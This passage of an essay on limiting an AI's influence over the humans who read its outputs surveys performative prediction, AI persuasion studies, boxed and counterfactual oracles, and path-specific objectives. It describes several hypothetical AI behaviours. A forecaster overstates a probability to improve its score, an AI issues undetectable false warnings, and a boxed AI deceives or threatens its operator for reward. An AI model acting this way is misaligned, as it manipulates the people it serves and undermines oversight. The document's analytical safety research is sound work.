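The wall panel in flat 1 shows that the heating will drop to 16 °C at 10 pm. Engineers can trace the AI's influence through queues, caches and walls until the tenant reads the panel. After that, the influence depends on what the tenant thinks and does, which can include propping open a fire door or talking to neighbours.

### How a label spreads through people

Suppose the engineers use Denning's labels again, so the text on the panel has the label {AI}. Whatever the tenant decides after reading it has the label {AI, tenant}. If the tenant props open the fire door, the door's position gets that label too. If the tenant complains about the cold to the neighbour in flat 2, the neighbour's later decisions also get the AI's label, including how they set their heater and how they vote at the next residents' meeting. Within a few weeks, the decisions of everyone in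 the building could have the AI's label.

A tenant's label still has to show the AI's influence when the tenant ignores the panel. A different schedule might have drawn the tenant's attention, so the decision to do nothing may also depend on the AI. Denning found the same implicit flow in programs that skip an assignment.

The labels are correct, because each one records only that a value may depend on the AI, but they make the policy useless. If the policy forbids the AI to influence the fire door, every building where a tenant can both read the panel and reach the door violates it. All of these buildings satisfy the policy if it instead lets the AI influence the tenant and the tenant influence the door. The ipurge function then keeps the AI's messages whenever a tenant acts after them, so the proof succeeds however much the door's position depends on what the AI wrote.

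The engineers could get a more useful guarantee by leaving the tenant out of the model, trusting the tenant's judgement, restricting the message, or isolating whoever reads it. Some AI designs instead remove the AI's reason for influencing the reader.

### Leaving the reader out

The proofs about the building's controller leave out the tenant's reactions, so the owner can't conclude from them that the fire door will be shut tonight.

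Forecasting has the same problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route, which becomes wrong when enough drivers follow it to cause congestion. Researchers call this performative prediction, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that it occurs whenever a prediction concerns people.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes two simple ways in which a forecast can change the probability of an event. Let p be the probability if nobody publishes a forecast, x the published forecast and q the probability afterwards. A self-fulfilling forecast pulls the probability towards itself:

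q = αx + (1 − α)p, where α is between 0 and 1.

A self-defeating forecast pushes the probability towards one half, and does so more strongly the more confident it is:

q = ½w + (1 − w)p, where w = 4(x − ½)².

For example, supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win may stay at home. If the candidate has a 90% chance of winning when no forecast is published, publishing "90%" reduces that chance to about 64%. The only forecast that would match the candidate's chance after publication is about 78%.

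Self-fulfilling forecasts are more worrying for confinement, because a forecaster can score better by changing the outcome. Suppose the residents will vote on a new boiler, the motion has a 60% chance of passing, and α is one half. The AI posts a forecast, which the owner scores by squared error. If the AI posts 60%, the chance stays at 60% and the average error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it posts 100%, the chance rises to 80% and the average error falls to 0.2 × 1² = 0.20, so the AI improves its score by overstating the chance.

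These two forecasts have names in the theory of performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) defines a model's performative risk as its average loss on the outcomes that occur after people respond to it. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes that the first model produced, as with the 60% forecast. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, as with the 100% forecast. Repeatedly retraining a model on new data is a way to seek stability, whereas directly minimising performative risk can reward a model for steering people.

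A forecaster can also predict what will happen under each action the reader might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. In its simplified example, a forecast of an outbreak would prompt measures that prevent the outbreak, and a forecast of no outbreak would lead to inaction that causes one, so every plain forecast is wrong. The forecast "an outbreak if you do nothing, none if you act" is correct. In general, the method works if the outcome Y depends on the forecast F only through the reader's action A:

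P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

This makes an accurate forecast possible, but the forecast still influences what the reader does. The AI could also lie without being caught. If it falsely warns that the breaker will trip unless the tenants switch off their heaters, and they do, nobody finds out whether the warning was true.

### Trusting the reader's judgement

The owner could instead treat a person as a release point, where untrusted advice becomes a trusted decision. The building's manager reads the AI's recommendations, and everything the manager then orders counts as trusted. This arrangement is common and often sensible, but the guarantee then depends on how well people resist a message designed to persuade them. Engineers can prove that a small gate accepts only four setpoints, but they have no comparable proof about a manager. Researchers have measured people's resistance to such messages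 in several large experiments.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by an average of 10.6 points compared with a control group. A single 200-word message, closer to what a wall panel can show, shifted it by roughly 7 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

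*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

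Two other results from that study matter for the manager's job. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading is less reassuring about a fire door than about a distant election, because a tenant who props the door open once has already created the danger.

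Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found, in two experiments with 14,779 people, that a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlations between the two effects (0.05 and 0.18) were not significant. The owner therefore can't use a change in tenants' opinions to predict whether a message will make them act.

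The evidence suggests that keeping the tenants' personal details from the AI would help only a little. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 participants hold short debates, some against GPT-4 and some against each other. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, politics and similar details, the odds that the opponent would agree more afterwards were 81.2% higher than against a human. Without those details, they were 21.9% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them. Their *Author Correction* (September 2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error (the correct p-value is 0.07). In the much larger experiments of 2025, personalization added less than half a point.

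All these studies used volunteers, most of the topics were political, and in the persuasion conversations the researchers had told the models to persuade. A heating schedule would presumably have a much smaller effect on opinions. But Tschantz and colleagues' theorem means that any real effect in a randomised experiment demonstrates interference, so nobody can assume that influence stops at a human reader. The experiments also don't set an upper limit on that influence, since a better model or a different message could have a larger effect.

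The safest way to use a manager as a release point is to assume, as with "endorse", that the order could be anything, and to make the rest of the building safe whatever it is. An AI gains little by persuading a manager who can choose only among the gate's four setpoints. But if the manager can also disconnect the smoke alarms, the endorsement provides no more protection than the manager's judgement does.

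### Restricting the message

Shorter messages persuade less. In the 2026 comparison with debaters, the researchers also limited an AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply, to match a human writer. It then made an average of about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Under these limits, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI, but it kept roughly 70% of its effect on opinion. A word limit that leaves room for an argument is therefore far from enough for noninterference.

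A panel that can show only 16, 18, 20 or 22 cannot display an argument. Because there are only four messages, the engineers can check how the tenant might react to each one. If the tenant might prop open the fire door when the panel shows 16, the owner can fit an alarm that sounds when the door stays open. But the engineers may still miss a reaction, and a number can have a hidden meaning for one reader, as it did for the burglar.

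The owner could go further and apply Lampson's masking rule, so that the panel shows the same text every day whatever the AI has chosen. The panel would then have no influence, but the tenant would still feel the cold at ten o'clock, because the AI is supposed to affect the temperature in flat 1, where the tenant lives. Any output that is useful to people also gives them something to react to.

### Sealing the reader in

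*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes isolating the reader along with the machine. Its design, boxed myopic AI (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the AI prints text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The AI tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero reward for the remaining steps.

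While the door is closed, the operator can't act on the AI's output outside the room, even if they believe all of it, provided the room blocks every side channel. Once the operator leaves, they can act on what they remember. The design then removes only the AI's incentive to influence what the operator does outside, because its rewards for that episode are already final.

Even that requires the AI to understand its situation correctly. It learns a model of the world from experience, and two models could fit its past equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator types, while in the other it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which the operator might be tricked into changing after leaving the room. An AI that believed the second model would have a reason to manipulate the operator.

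Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI prefer models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses up to ℓ memory cells gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Tracking how events outside the room affect the reward should take extra memory, so when β is small, models that track this get much less weight. They call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode caused. They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the AI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

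The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is indirect. Among successful AI systems on a public leaderboard, those that handled larger environments used more memory. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes the AI needs before it settles on benign models, and Cohen and colleagues give only informal arguments about the period before that. The algorithm would need far too much computation to run.

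Cohen and colleagues also consider what the AI could do to the operator within the rules. Its reward depends on convincing the operator, so it has a reason to give a wrong answer that looks right. It could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They reply that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That is true, but an operator who does nothing also doesn't use the answer they entered the room to get.

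### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes the incentive in a different way. Suppose the owner asks it to predict the building's peak electricity demand next Tuesday, F. Once in a while, at random, the computer hides the answer o from everyone. This is an erasure event, E. A meter then records the actual demand, and software gives the oracle a reward of −(F − o)². In all other cases the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. With I equal to 1 during an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

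R = −I × (F − o)².

The answer affects the reward only when nobody reads it, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. Its best answer is E(F | E), the expected demand given that nobody sees the prediction. This argument holds for answers of any length, so the oracle doesn't need to choose from a fixed list.

The answer still affects whoever reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A prediction changed a company's profit only if people saw it, in which case the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the fully trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error on published predictions never disappeared, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the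 prediction.

A warning can be useful because people who read it can act to prevent what it predicts. If the oracle predicts that demand will trip the breaker on Tuesday, the tenants can make the prediction false by doing their washing on Wednesday. But they might also heat their flats early and trip the breaker on Monday, even though the oracle's objective gave it no incentive to cause that.

The owner can also undermine an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and publishing its answer. The demand that determines the first oracle's reward then depends on that answer, so the first oracle is no longer predicting a world without readers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. The owner then never loses an answer, but the oracle's accuracy depends on how well that model describes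 a world without readers.

### Removing one path from the objective

An AI that acts continually can't stop after each answer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) therefore changes how the AI calculates the value of its actions. The paper divides the world into ordinary state and "delicate" state, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. For each action, the AI estimates the reward it would get if it took that action but the delicate state developed as it would have under some default action. The calculation thus excludes any reward the AI could gain by changing the delicate state.

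The simplest example is a robot fetching an ice cream. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Under a path-specific objective, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the short route whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

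Suppose the owner of the flats rewards the AI for low bills and satisfied tenants. An ordinary AI might post messages that persuade the tenants to like cold rooms. If the tenants' preferences are delicate state, the AI gets no reward from changing them. But it might still post messages about cold rooms for another purpose, such as explaining the schedule, and change the tenants' preferences as a side effect.

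Farquhar and colleagues say that such side effects remain, and their second experiment shows them. They simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, and didn't make the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

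The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, but acknowledge that proving stability is difficult. The persuasion experiments show that people's opinions respond to the right pressure, but the models in them were trying to persuade, so the experiments don't show what happens when an AI has no such aim.

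### Limits on influence over a person

One could try to specify which kinds of influence over a person are acceptable, instead of changing what the AI wants. Andrew Critch has proposed doing this with boundaries, which Critch (2023) describes as the approximate causal separation of regions, such as the inside and outside of a cell or a family's yard. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the world into the inside of a living system (V), its environment (E), and a boundary between them. The system acts through the boundary's active part (A) and perceives through the passive part (P).

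Critch calls information that gets in without passing through the passive boundary infiltration. At each moment it is the conditional mutual information

I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P),

where V′ and A′ are the values at the next moment. It is zero if, once we know the system's own state and what it perceives, the environment tells us nothing more about what the system will do next. Exfiltration is the corresponding measure for information that leaks out, such as a person's private thoughts.

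If we take the tenant's senses as the passive boundary, carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler causes infiltration, because it affects the tenant's brain without the tenant perceiving it. A message on the panel doesn't, because the tenant sees it. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't separate honest advice from skilful deception, so a guarantee of zero infiltration would allow every conversation in the persuasion experiments.

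Critch also considers cases where a system opens its own boundary. Two single-celled organisms may exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary if each opens up by following its own decision rule. By that standard, an AI may influence a tenant who has asked for its advice. This resembles ordinary consent, but it doesn't solve the problem of persuasion. Critch's decision rule describes how a person's perceptions change their inner state as well as their actions, so a tenant who believes a clever lie is still following the rule.

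In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the social norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which the sender shares it. A tenant may tell the manager the dates of a holiday so that the manager can turn down the heating. If the AI displays those dates in the entrance hall, it breaks the terms on which the tenant shared them.

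Extending the theory from privacy to influence would give the owner a rule that information-flow labels can't express. For instance, the rule could allow the AI to tell tenants when the heating will change, but not how to vote on the new boiler. Software could enforce part of such a rule by checking the sender, the recipient and the type of message. But it would still have to classify "a new boiler would have kept you warmer tonight" as heating news or campaigning, which depends on what the message means. Moon and Varshney left meaning out of their containment proofs.
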